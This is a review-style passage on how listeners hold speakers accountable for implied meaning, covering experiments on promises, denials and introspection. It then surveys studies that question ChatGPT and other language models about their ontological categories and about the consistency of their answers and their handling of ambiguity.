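Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, argued that listeners hold speakers to what they mean, whether or not they say it outright, and especially when both know that the listener will rely on it. They tested this with stories about broken promises. In one, Jack tells Ben that he needs his €200 back by Monday to pay the rent. Ben answers, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back," and pays on Thursday. In a second version, Ben adds "before Monday". In a third, he also says "before Monday", but the rent is not due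 until later in the week, so Jack loses nothing.

Each of 255 American and Canadian adults read one version of one story and rated, from 0 to 5, whether the speaker owed an apology, whether they would rely on him in future, and whether he had failed to keep his promise. None of the ratings differed significantly between the versions with stated and unstated deadlines. People judged the speaker more leniently when nobody had relied on the deadline, even though he had stated it and missed it. The version they read accounted for about 19% of the variation in willingness to rely on the speaker and 16% of the variation in judgments of whether he had broken his promise (η² = 0.19 and 0.16).

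A second study, with 294 people, tested implied promises. In one version, Thomas invites James to a lunch and says nobody should arrive empty-handed. James replies, "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings nothing. People were about as unwilling to rely on a speaker like James as on one who had said, "I'll bring some food," but they were more likely to say the speaker who had explicitly offered food had broken a promise. Differences between the versions accounted for 29% of the variation in willingness to rely on the speaker. The apology ratings are hard to interpret because the article's text and the caption of its graph differ on which differences were significant.

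A third study, with 310 people, used a video and a comic strip. In the comic strip, it is raining, and a man tells a colleague that he is going to "fetch something" and returns with one umbrella. Participants trusted him no more than a man who had promised two umbrellas, although they thought the second man owed more of an apology. The video, in which someone leaves a friend's laptop unattended, produced almost no differences. Bonalumi and colleagues suspect the video failed to show that the laptop's owner no longer needed the promise, since the other people at the table had not agreed to watch the laptop either.

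The evidence that people are accountable for what they mean is therefore good when the question is future trust, but weaker when the question is whether they have broken a promise. Even for trust, finding no significant difference between stated and unstated promises doesn't prove that there is none.

### Why the results differ

Hall and Mazzarella (2023) offer a partial explanation in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*. Jack had to fill in a time to understand what Ben was promising. Many linguists call this enrichment and count it as part of what a speaker explicitly communicates, so Ben's unstated deadline was not an implication in the same sense as Joe's remark about Louis.

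Hall and Mazzarella tested whether speakers lose as much trust for enriched statements as for complete ones, using stories like those of the 2018 study. In one, a manager asks whether there is time to hold a focus group before a deadline. One assistant answers, "You have enough time to organize a focus group." Another says, "You have time," and a third says, "A focus group is a good idea." The deadline turns out to be the next morning.

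A second study gave the speakers a reason to deceive and distinguished two kinds of enrichment. A completion supplies what a sentence needs to make a definite claim, as when "Marie is ready" means that she is ready for an interview. An expansion adds to a sentence that already makes a definite claim, as when "Max stored the files on his laptop and they got stolen" suggests that the files got stolen because he stored them there.

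| Situation | Speakers compared | Trusted the first | Trusted the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly an honest mistake | Complete statement, enriched statement | 45% | 55% |
| Possibly an honest mistake | Complete statement, implication | 26% | 74% |
| Possibly an honest mistake | Enriched statement, implication | 31% | 69% |
| Deliberate deception | Complete statement, completion | 79% | 21% |
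| Deliberate deception | Completion, implication | 21% | 79% |
| Deliberate deception | Complete statement, expansion | 36% | 64% |
| Deliberate deception | Expansion, implication | 46% | 54% |

Each row is based on 38 to 52 people, after the researchers excluded those who didn't recognise the implication. The differences in the first row and the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

The vaccine sentence needs a completion to supply its missing comparison. If the pharmacist had known that the new vaccine was worse than the old one and had chosen his words to mislead, people would probably have treated him at least as harshly as if he had said "safer than the old vaccine". In the study they were harsher, which Hall and Mazzarella had not expected. They suggest that participants may have seen the incomplete sentence as a sly attempt to leave a way out. But completions and expansions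 appeared in different stories, three of each, so the stories may explain some of the difference.

Enrichment can't explain everything, because James's promise to bring food was a real implication and people still trusted him no more than a speaker who had made the promise explicitly. The tasks also differed. Mazzarella and colleagues made people choose between two speakers side by side, which brings out small differences, while Bonalumi and colleagues had them rate one speaker alone. A broken promise may also differ from a false statement about a projector, because the listener has made plans and the speaker could have kept his word.

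Some evidence also suggests that people don't assess the stated and implied parts of a message separately. *Take my word for it* describes experiments in which whether the implied part was true affected listeners' judgments of the speaker's commitment to the stated part as well. A low rating for the pharmacist's commitment to his literal words might therefore partly reflect what those words implied.

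### When people accept "That's not what I meant"

A speaker can try to escape a commitment by denying the meaning that the listener inferred. Mazzarella (2021) writes in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!* that a full denial usually includes an alternative meaning. She discusses Elizabeth Camp's example of an estate agent whose clients are a couple of a different race or sexual orientation from most people in the area. The agent tells them that they might feel more comfortable in a "transitional" neighbourhood. If they accuse her of bigotry, the agent can say she only meant that the area is full of families with young children, and that the couple would find more people to socialise with elsewhere.

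With this denial, the agent asks the couple to imagine a different conversation, in which the agent was thinking about their not having children. Mazzarella argues that the denial's plausibility depends on whether that context is a good enough alternative to the real one, given how much mental effort it takes to reinterpret the remark and what the new interpretation would explain. The pharmacist's denial is not very plausible by this standard, because the parent had asked about replacing one vaccine with another, and a comparison with adults would not have helped her decide.

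A speaker may benefit even from an implausible denial. Steven Pinker gives the example of a driver who asks a police officer whether they could "take care of the ticket here". An honest officer will probably recognise the bribe but be unable to prove it, so the driver gets a ticket and avoids arrest.

Researchers have tested how actual denials affect blame, using stories about broken commitments. In one, a bartender says, "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg," which suggests that he will do them in that order, but he doesn't follow that order. Among 387 participants, a denial such as "I didn't say I would do that first" reduced blame when the inferred meaning had mattered little in the context, or when it was an implication separate from the statement itself. It did not reduce blame when the inferred meaning was part of the statement itself or had clearly mattered. The effects were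 small, and all the factors together explained about 8% of the variation in blame.

Other experiments measured blame and interpretation separately, using stories in which an answer misleads a listener. Among 507 people, the odds of a higher blame rating were about 1.9 times as great when the speaker had something to gain from misleading the listener, but a denial by the speaker made no significant difference. Another 752 people judged what the speaker had meant. They were more willing to accept the speaker's alternative meaning after a denial, and the speaker's incentive made no significant difference. People can apparently believe that a speaker meant something innocent and still blame him for misleading someone. The researchers warn, however, that some participants may have reported the interpretation they could defend in an argument rather than the one they found most natural.

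### Whether people know why they answered

All these experiments measure what listeners think of speakers. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in their 1977 article "Telling More Than We Can Know" that people often lack direct access to the causes of their own judgements and choices, so speakers may not know what lay behind their own words.

In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. In another study, students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. The hints raised how often students gave those answers from 10% to 20%. A student who had memorised "ocean–moon"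 was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but would explain that Tide was the best-known brand or that her mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer "Why?" by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice. They pointed out that observers who had only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the participants. A participant's explanation can be correct, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

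Critics objected to the standard Nisbett and Wilson used. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the researchers knew the effect of the word pairs only because they had compared groups of students. A student who had seen one list could not make that comparison, so her failure to mention the list does not show that she was unaware of her own thoughts. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, especially during a task, and that many of the failures came from asking people later about things they had never attended to.

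In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested another explanation for the stocking result. Position may have affected choices only through the order in which shoppers examined the pairs. A shopper who moved from left to right, and preferred each new pair unless an earlier one was better, would have chosen the last. If she said it seemed the finest, she may have been reporting her thought correctly, even though she didn't know what had produced it.

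Asking "Which did you mean?" also differs from asking "Why did you say that?" The student who named Tide might be wrong about why the word came to mind, but she certainly knew she meant the detergent and not the movement of the sea. Nisbett and Wilson's results therefore give the parent less reason to doubt the pharmacist when he says which vaccine he meant than when he explains why he called it safer.

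### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to check people's explanations against a known choice. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three trials per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

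Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps as they happened. The total rose to about a quarter when researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Most people explained a choice they had not made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although only the woman in the rejected photograph wore them. The explanations were about as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told the two apart by these qualities. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

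The effect also occurs with options that differ more than two attractive strangers, who may be easy to confuse. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Lars Hall and colleagues (2010) let people taste pairs of jams and smell pairs of teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before participants sampled their favourite again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

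The way an interviewer asks about a choice can greatly affect whether people notice a swap. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps in those cases. This suggests that people often have more information about a choice than they use when someone just asks for their reasons.

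### Reversed opinions

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a questionnaire. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. As a participant turned the page, a strip with two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed their opposites underneath. Someone who had agreed that such monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed.

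The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. About half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. They had just read the reversed statement aloud and still had it in front of them, so they are unlikely to have misheard or misread it. They may have had only weak opinions on some issues, or assumed that they had misread the statement the first time and were now correcting themselves.

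Later experiments tested whether the new opinions last. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of people's answers to political questions, then asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to give arguments as well. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week after it, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the group that gave arguments had shifted considerably more. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same result.

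Both groups had seen false answers, so something about giving reasons apparently made people adopt the answers more fully. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or they remembered having argued for that side. A request for reasons can therefore help create the commitment that the questioner is asking about. Other requests may not have this effect, since the change here began with a false record of what the person had said. But a questioner who misunderstands an ambiguous answer, states her interpretation as fact and asks for reasons may accidentally do something similar. Researchers can also plant a reply in a language model's side of a conversation to see whether the model defends words it did not write.

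### Separate evidence for each

A participant who argues for government monitoring can expect others to hold him to that view, although his original mark shows that he rejected it a few minutes earlier. Samuel Bronston may have been in the opposite position. If he mentioned his company's Swiss account to suggest that he had never had a personal one, he meant that denial when he answered, but the Supreme Court ruled that implying it was not perjury.

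The parent therefore needs separate evidence about the pharmacist's accountability and about his intention. To show that he is accountable for the comparison with the old vaccine, she can point out that she asked about switching and that he knew she would rely on his answer. This would be enough even if he sincerely remembers thinking about adults. A record from before her complaint, such as a note he made while looking up the two vaccines, would be better evidence of what he had in mind than his explanation now, which could be fluent, detailed and honest but still wrong.

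## Case studies that question ChatGPT about its categories

*The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (Köhler and Neuhaus, 2024) tests how much one can learn from ChatGPT 3.5's answers about what it is committed to. The model wrote nothing down before it answered, so its answers were the only evidence. Köhler and Neuhaus asked it about things like monkeys, hammers, shadows and flags, and tried to work out which kinds of thing would have to exist for its texts to be true.

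Computer scientists call a systematic account of this sort an ontology. They write ontologies so that, for example, two hospitals can combine their databases without confusing a disease with its diagnosis. A top-level ontology covers only the most general kinds, such as objects and events. People had begun using chatbots to help write ontologies. Köhler and Neuhaus wanted to know whether ChatGPT's texts already followed a top-level ontology, which might clash with existing ones.

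### The commitments of a text

Their definition is a relative of Quine's criterion that uses entailment. A text *T* is committed to things of kind *K* if and only if

*T* ⊨ ∃*x* *K*(*x*),

where ⊨ means "logically entails". "A child in the trial had a fever" is committed to children, because it cannot be true unless there is at least one child. An ontology of *T* is then a set of sentences about how these kinds are related, and it should contradict as few sentences of *T* as possible.

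If the definition is taken literally, the answers that Köhler and Neuhaus studied have few commitments. Logicians usually translate "A hammer is a tool" as ∀*x* ( Hammer(*x*) → Tool(*x*) ), or "anything that is a hammer is a tool". This would be true even if there were no hammers, just as "A unicorn has one horn" can be true without unicorns. A text that only explains what hammers are is therefore not committed to the existence of hammers unless the reader adds the assumption, natural in this case, that it is about existing things.

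Köhler and Neuhaus ascribe these commitments to ChatGPT's texts, not to ChatGPT itself. A parrot could learn to say "There are possible worlds!", but nobody would say it believes in them, because it neither understands the words nor wants to communicate anything. They think the same is true of language models. They also reject the suggestion that a model's words might reflect the combined views of the millions of people who wrote its training texts, as a parrot's words reflect its trainer's views. Their reason is that a small change to a prompt can make a model contradict what it wrote before, so its texts do not express one coherent view.

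This argument from inconsistency is weaker than the parrot argument. People contradict themselves too, and we don't conclude that they have no views. Köhler and Neuhaus also report a core of categories that ChatGPT used consistently, roughly as one would expect if it had absorbed a common view from its training texts. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a less demanding idea of commitment from the computer scientist Nicola Guarino, in which a speaker who uses a language commits to a particular way of dividing up the world, even unknowingly. A model's poor self-knowledge would not matter on that account, though one would still have to show that the model is a speaker.

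The definition works without settling this, but the questioner has to decide where the text *T* ends. If *T* is only the model's first answer, no follow-up reply can change its commitments. If *T* is the whole conversation, each reply can add commitments but never remove them, because in classical logic adding sentences never removes a consequence. A model that wrote "There was a trial" and then "I was wrong, there was no trial" would still be committed to the trial. Hamblin's commitment store handles retractions better because a speaker can remove a statement from it.

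### From a monkey and a hammer to a list of categories

Köhler and Neuhaus began with an indirect question, "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" ChatGPT described each and then wrote that a monkey is a living organism and a hammer is an inanimate object. The question had not mentioned either category, so ChatGPT introduced the distinction.

They then used such categories in further questions. In some, they asked ChatGPT for another comparison, such as the difference between a monkey and the monkey's behaviour. In others, they tested a borderline case ("Are shadows inanimate objects?") or asked how two categories are related ("Are there objects that are both animate and inanimate?"). They found the questions about relations less reliable, because ChatGPT's replies to them sometimes didn't fit its answers about particular examples.

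Finally, they asked similar questions in different wordings and kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently. They also published transcripts so readers could check how they arrived at each category.

The method resembles the fieldwork that Matthewson recommends and, like the random probe, it lets the respondent supply the first distinction in its own words. But from the second round on, the questioner chooses which of the respondent's words to repeat, and a category that appears in every question will probably appear in the replies too.

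### Why asking directly misled them

Köhler and Neuhaus also tried the quicker method of asking ChatGPT directly, "What are the most general ontological categories that you use to organize your knowledge?" ChatGPT answered with categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used when it compared monkeys with hammers, and small changes to the question produced different lists. A question that contains the phrase "ontological categories" looks like a request for an essay on philosophy, and the model's training data included many such essays.

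Asking for definitions was not much better. ChatGPT defined physical entities as those with "a tangible, material existence" and abstract entities as those without it. If *M*(*x*) means that *x* has such an existence, the definitions are

Physical(*x*) ↔ *M*(*x*)

Abstract(*x*) ↔ ¬*M*(*x*)

Under these definitions, everything must be either physical or abstract, and nothing can be both. But when asked whether anything is both, ChatGPT offered national flags as things with both kinds of characteristic. When asked in the same session whether a national flag is a physical or an abstract object, it replied that a flag is physical and not abstract. At least sometimes, it also wrote that shadows lack a tangible, material existence but are not abstract, which the definitions rule out.

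The two replies about flags may not strictly contradict each other. A flag could be a piece of cloth that has an abstract characteristic, such as standing for a country, without being an abstract object. The forced choice between "physical" and "abstract" did not include this option. A follow-up such as "If all the cloth flags were burned, would the national flag still exist?" might have shown whether ChatGPT was writing about the cloth or the design.

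Köhler and Neuhaus conclude that ChatGPT has no introspection about its commitments. In their examples, its descriptions of its categories did not match how it used them. This could happen if ChatGPT had no introspection, but also if it had some and described the results badly. People's definitions fail in the same way, so a bad definition can't show which explanation is true.

### The categories that stayed the same

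The most general category was "entity", which ChatGPT divided into concrete and abstract. The terms varied between conversations, but the division stayed roughly the same.

| Category | What it contained | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (concrete) | Natural things, living or not, and artificial things | Birds, stones, tools |
| Occurrences (concrete) | Actions, phenomena and behaviour | A skateboarder's kickflip, birds flying south |
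| Abstract entities | Concepts, values, processes and characteristics | Time, moral values, photosynthesis |
| Features (concrete or abstract) | Details that describe an individual thing | The roundness of one apple |

Much of ChatGPT's categorization is familiar. The distinction between living and non-living things goes back to Aristotle, and Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used top-level ontology, also has categories for objects, occurrences and functions. But ChatGPT's texts first divided everything into abstract and concrete, and Basic Formal Ontology has no category for abstract things.

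ChatGPT treated processes oddly. It classified a kickflip as a concrete action but a ride on a skateboard as a process, and therefore abstract, although processes consist of individual actions. It also classified photosynthesis as abstract, even though photosynthesis happens in leaves and people can measure it. ChatGPT may have been using "process" to mean a general pattern, with each ride or each leaf's activity as an instance. Asking "How long did the process take?" would help test this, because a particular ride has a duration but a general pattern does not.

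Some commitments appeared only when the researchers asked about them. According to some philosophers, when a duck sits on a table, there is also a third object made up of both. ChatGPT's earlier answers included no such object, but when the researchers asked about it directly, ChatGPT suggested that there might be an abstract conceptual construct, "duck/table". Nothing in the earlier answers required this construct, so the question seems to have led ChatGPT to invent it. If *T* is the whole conversation, *T* is now committed to one more abstract thing because of the question.

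### Coins, glaciers and Kirk Douglas

In other answers, ChatGPT put one thing into categories that should exclude each other, which Köhler and Neuhaus call "ontological overload". For example, it described a coin as both concrete and abstract. An ontology would separate the coin, a piece of metal, from the value it represents. Ordinary English uses "coin" for both, much as it uses "book" for a copy and a text. A person who says a coin is "small, round and worth two euros" is not mistaken about the metal, and it isn't clear that ChatGPT was either.

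ChatGPT classified glaciers as objects in one conversation and as occurrences in another, but never as both in the same session. It may have settled on one way of describing flowing ice in each conversation. It may also have picked a category once and then kept to it because the earlier answer was part of its input.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether Kirk Douglas, who died in 2020, is the father of Michael Douglas, and it said yes. When they asked whether this entails that Kirk Douglas exists, it first said that it does, then said that he "no longer exists in the physical sense" but that his legacy lives on. Presentists hold that only present things exist, while eternalists hold that past and future things exist too. Köhler and Neuhaus think ChatGPT switched between these views.

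Their definition depends on the word "exist", so the switch affects what the definition implies. In standard logic, "Kirk Douglas is the father of Michael Douglas" entails ∃*x* Father(*x*, Michael), which has no tense. An eternalist can take the formula to be about everything that exists at any time. A presentist has to add a past tense or deny that the original sentence is literally true. So whether the text is committed to Kirk Douglas depends on which sense of "exist" the reader uses. One could ask ChatGPT, "Do you mean that he exists now, or that he existed at some time?", but it could answer without having had a view on the question before. Most people who call Kirk Douglas the father of Michael Douglas have probably never considered the question.

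### When a text contradicts itself

In classical logic, a text that contradicts itself entails every sentence. Suppose a text contains both "The flag is abstract" and "The flag is not abstract". The first sentence implies that either the flag is abstract or unicorns exist. The second rules out the first option, so unicorns exist. By Köhler and Neuhaus's definition, a text with one such contradiction is committed to the existence of unicorns and everything else.

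They know that ChatGPT's texts can be inconsistent, so an ontology of *T* only has to agree with *T* as far as possible. But that clause applies to the ontology, which one writes after listing what the text is committed to, and that list already includes unicorns.

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to reason from inconsistent premises in 1970, and it can repair the definition. Take every maximal consistent part of the text, meaning a set of its sentences that is consistent but would stop being so if one added any of the others. Then count the text as committed to *K*s only if every one of these parts entails that *K*s exist. Suppose the text is:

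1. This is a national flag.
2. It is a physical object.
3. It is an abstract object.
4. It is not an abstract object.

The text has two maximal consistent parts, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Both entail that there is a flag and a physical object. Only {1, 2, 3} entails that there is an abstract object, and neither entails that there are unicorns. The text is therefore committed to flags and physical objects, but not to abstract objects or unicorns, which seems right.

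However, one careless definition can make the repair too cautious. ChatGPT's definitions also imply a fifth sentence, "Nothing is both physical and abstract." The maximal consistent parts are then {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 5}. The last doesn't entail that there is a physical object, so the text is now committed only to flags, although most readers would still see a commitment to physical objects in it.

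A simpler precaution is to treat each session as a separate text. Two sessions with conflicting answers about glaciers are then two consistent texts with different commitments, and one can count how many sessions have each commitment. This wouldn't help with contradictions within a session, such as the possible one about flags.

### Chance or a change of sense

In one conversation, ChatGPT classified a shadow as a concrete entity because, it wrote, a shadow is an observable and tangible part of the physical world. Asked the same question in another conversation, it wrote that a shadow is "not a concrete entity in the same sense as a physical object". It described a shadow as an absence of light that is observable but not tangible.

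Köhler and Neuhaus think the different answers are purely a matter of chance. They consider whether "entity" covered anything at all in the first reply and only objects in the second, but dismiss such explanations as "semantic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, because readers can't help treating the text as if someone had meant something by it.

Some of their own findings count against this. They mention that one can set the model to give the same output whenever it receives the same prompt, but that tiny changes in wording may still produce conflicting answers. Those conflicts must come from the wording, since the setting removes the randomness. They also noticed that when ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about a category, it sometimes did the same for the broader category above it. Shadows are a kind of phenomenon, and ChatGPT also classified phenomena as concrete on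 some occasions and abstract on others. Independent random errors would be unlikely to follow the hierarchy like this.

Neuhaus and Hastings explain such conflicts better in *The illusory goal of automating ontology development* (2024). Experts often disagree about whether one thing is a kind of another, and their texts reflect this. A model trained on those texts learns to continue either side of the argument, so it may answer the same question both ways. Which answer appears may be random, but both answers come from the experts' disagreement.

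Chance and a change of sense can also occur together. A model could choose randomly between two senses of "entity" and then give the correct answer for whichever sense it had chosen. To test this, one could ask in forty fresh sessions whether a shadow is a concrete entity, and then ask in each session, "Is a kickflip a concrete entity?" A kickflip is an event, so the answer should be yes if "entity" covers everything and no if it covers only objects. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

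| Explanation | Sessions that said yes about the shadow | Sessions that said no about the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| "Entity" changed its sense | 18 of 20 say yes about the kickflip | 2 of 20 say yes about the kickflip |
| The sense stayed the same and only the shadow answers varied | 18 of 20 say yes about the kickflip | 18 of 20 say yes about the kickflip |

A model that has just written "no" may simply be more likely to write it again. A researcher can check for this by asking "Are all concrete entities objects?" in some sessions. The correct answer is no in the broad sense and yes in the narrow sense, so a habit of repeating the last answer would produce the opposite pattern.

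Even a clear pattern would not show which sense of "entity" the model used when it answered about the shadow. That answer is already in the context when the model answers about the kickflip, so the model could infer a sense from it that played no part in the original answer. Fixing the sense beforehand is safer. Half of a new set of sessions would begin with "Use 'entity' for anything that exists, including events," and the other half with "Use 'entity' only for physical objects." If the answers about shadows then agree within each half, the ambiguity of "entity" probably caused the original conflict. If they still vary, something else must be contributing.

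"Tangible" might be one such thing. ChatGPT called the shadow tangible in one reply and denied that it was a tangible object in the other. One could follow Chalmers's method by barring both "entity" and "tangible" and asking whether a person can touch a shadow. If ChatGPT answers no in every session, the disagreement was probably only about words.

### Fourteen questions for four systems

Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) mostly asked direct questions. They put 14 questions about ontology to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard once, for a total of 56 exchanges, and listed all the questions and answers in an appendix. They work in human–computer interaction, where an unnoticed assumption about what something is can limit what people think of designing.

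Köhler and Neuhaus's reasoning implies that direct questions of this kind mainly show what a model writes when ontology is the topic. One of the questions, "What is a human?", was less direct because it didn't ask for a theory of categories. All four systems' answers assumed that a human is a biological individual, though they could have started from a person's relationships or community.

Each system answered only once, so the study can't show whether any of them would have given the same answer if asked again. All four systems agreed, which makes an accident less likely, although they had probably learned from many of the same texts. It is also unclear what the answers commit to. Describing humans as biological individuals entails that there are biological individuals, but it doesn't entail that relationships are unimportant to what a human is. Finding out whether the answers ruled out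 the importance of relationships or only left it out would require a follow-up question, such as "Could someone who had never met another person be fully human?"

### What makes a sentence true

Guizzardi and Guarino (2023), in *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation*, describe a more systematic way to choose follow-up questions, which they call ontological unpacking. It consists of asking what in the world would make a statement true (what philosophers call its truthmaker). They apply the method to the diagrams people draw when designing databases, not to chatbots.

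One of their examples is a diagram in which people are "treated by" healthcare providers and some people are in "a more serious condition" than others. For the comparison, they suppose that each medical condition has a severity from 0 to 100. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of conditions that person *x* has, and *s*(*c*) the severity of condition *c*. If *x* and *y* both have at least one condition, then *x* is in a more serious condition than *y* if and only if

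∃*c* ∈ *C*(*x*) ∀*d* ∈ *C*(*y*): *s*(*c*) > *s*(*d*).

In words, *x* has at least one condition more severe than any of *y*'s. If Paul has one condition with a severity of 70 and John has three with a severity of 60 each, Paul's condition is more serious under this rule. A doctor who cares about a patient's total burden of illness might disagree, and Guizzardi and Guarino describe their rule as a radical simplification. Writing the rule down makes the disagreement visible. It also shows that the truthmakers are the medical conditions, and that Paul and John need no connection to each other.

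"Treated by" is different, because John and the hospital could both exist, with all their own properties, without the hospital treating him. Something else, a treatment, has to connect them. Once the diagram includes treatments, one can ask questions that the original left open, such as whether several hospitals can share one treatment, and whether John can have several treatments at once or only one after another.

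Guizzardi and Guarino then unpack the same diagram in another way. In their first version, a treatment is a set of commitments and claims between a patient and an organisation, and someone is a patient while these are in force. In the second, a treatment is a past event, a patient is anyone who took part in one as a patient, and providers can be individual people as well as organisations. A program that generates possible cases for the second version produced one in which one person was both patient and provider in the same treatment. The designer might not have intended this, and could rule it out after seeing it.

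Both versions fit the original diagram, so unpacking can't show which one its designer had in mind, but it gives a questioner a list of differences to ask about. For the vaccine sentence, the parent could ask, "Which facts would make this true?" If the model answers that the rate of reactions among children is lower with the new vaccine than with the old one, it has given the comparison and part of the sense without choosing from a list. Those facts are different from the evidence for the sentence, since the rates would be the same even if nobody had run a trial.

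The model's answer may itself need clarifying, because "reactions" can mean any reactions or only serious ones. Guizzardi makes a similar point in *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability* (2025) about systems that explain an AI's decision by producing, for example, a diagram of the steps that led to it. He argues that nobody can interpret such a diagram without knowing what its symbols stand for, so the diagram is only the start of an explanation.

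### What uncounted conversations can show

Köhler and Neuhaus write that ChatGPT's answers were consistent in most cases but inconsistent in a significant number. They do not report how many times they asked each question or how often the answers agreed. Their examples can still refute general claims. For instance, one session in which ChatGPT's definitions conflict with its classifications shows that its definitions were not always a reliable guide to how it used words.

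Stability is harder to establish this way, because the paper links to only three main conversations and several shorter ones. If ChatGPT classified something differently in one session out of five, three independent sessions would still agree about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), and the category would look stable. The researchers also decided which differently worded answers used the same category, and nobody else repeated that judgement.

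These findings describe GPT-3.5 and Bard, which developers have since replaced with much more capable models. The newer models might notice in their written reasoning that "entity" has two senses, but no one appears to have published a repeat of either study on models from 2025 or 2026. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, by Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, has a similar title but tested whether models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, could recall the identification codes that published ontologies give to their concepts. That test doesn't measure consistency, since a model could know every code in the Gene Ontology and still classify a shadow differently in each conversation.

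These case studies would be easy to repeat because the published transcripts contain the questions. A researcher could decide in advance what counts as the same answer, put each question to a current model in a hundred fresh sessions, and have two people classify the replies separately.

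## Controlled experiments on models' answers to follow-up questions

Köhler and Neuhaus found that ChatGPT sometimes changed its answers between conversations, but they didn't report how often. Other researchers have put fixed lists of questions to several models and counted the replies. They mostly asked whether a model still accepted a fact it had stated, whether it would keep a correct answer when someone objected, or how confident it was. They seldom asked which reading of an answer the model had meant. Their results help the parent judge how much weight to give a consistent reply.

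### Checking a model against its own facts

A model that writes "Apple was founded in 1976" has interpreted "Apple" as the company, because the sentence can only be about the company. In *Behavioral Testing*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) checked whether models later confirmed such facts. They tested six models, which developers have since replaced, on 49 names that companies share with animals, fruits, mythical characters, people, places or abstract ideas.

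The researchers first made sure that every model could describe both meanings of each name when the prompt specified one. They then asked for a property that was meant to fit only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year. The models answered correctly 80% of the time, and 90.5% when the prompt included a hint such as "company". Without a hint, they did better on questions about the meaning they usually favoured (85.4%) than on those about the other one (74.5%).

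Some of the errors are debatable. When the researchers asked for the speed of "Jaguar", all six models gave the speeds of cars. The researchers counted this as wrong because they had meant the animal, but the question could also refer to the car.

To test consistency, the researchers turned each model's answer into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any company with "Apple" in its name started in 1976. Their percentages imply these counts for the 49 companies:

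| Model | Confirmed everything it had stated | Confirmed part of it | Denied all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixtral | 43 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral | 36 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma | 35 | 0 | 14 |

Because some models' replies varied, the researchers asked each question five times and accepted a single "yes" as confirmation. This was lenient, since a model that said yes only 30% of the time would pass 83% of such checks (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.83). But the prompt also made the test stricter by telling the models to answer "No" if they couldn't answer, so some denials may only have meant "I don't know".

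The follow-up question mentioned a company, so it tested whether the model's replies still agreed with the fact, not which meaning of "Apple" it had used. GPT-3.5's replies contradicted about a quarter of its own statements about companies, although each statement had one obvious reading. A later reply that conflicts with the vaccine sentence therefore doesn't show the parent that the sentence had no definite reading.

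### Recognising ambiguity and raising it

A user can also ask a model directly whether its sentence is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) asked ten models whether each of 1,000 search-engine questions was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 425 of the questions as clear and 575 as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to answer the questions and used another model to check whether the replies asked for clarification.

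| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification of ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The ten models recognized 15% to 80% of ambiguous questions but asked clarifying questions in only 0.2% to 4.9% of replies. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

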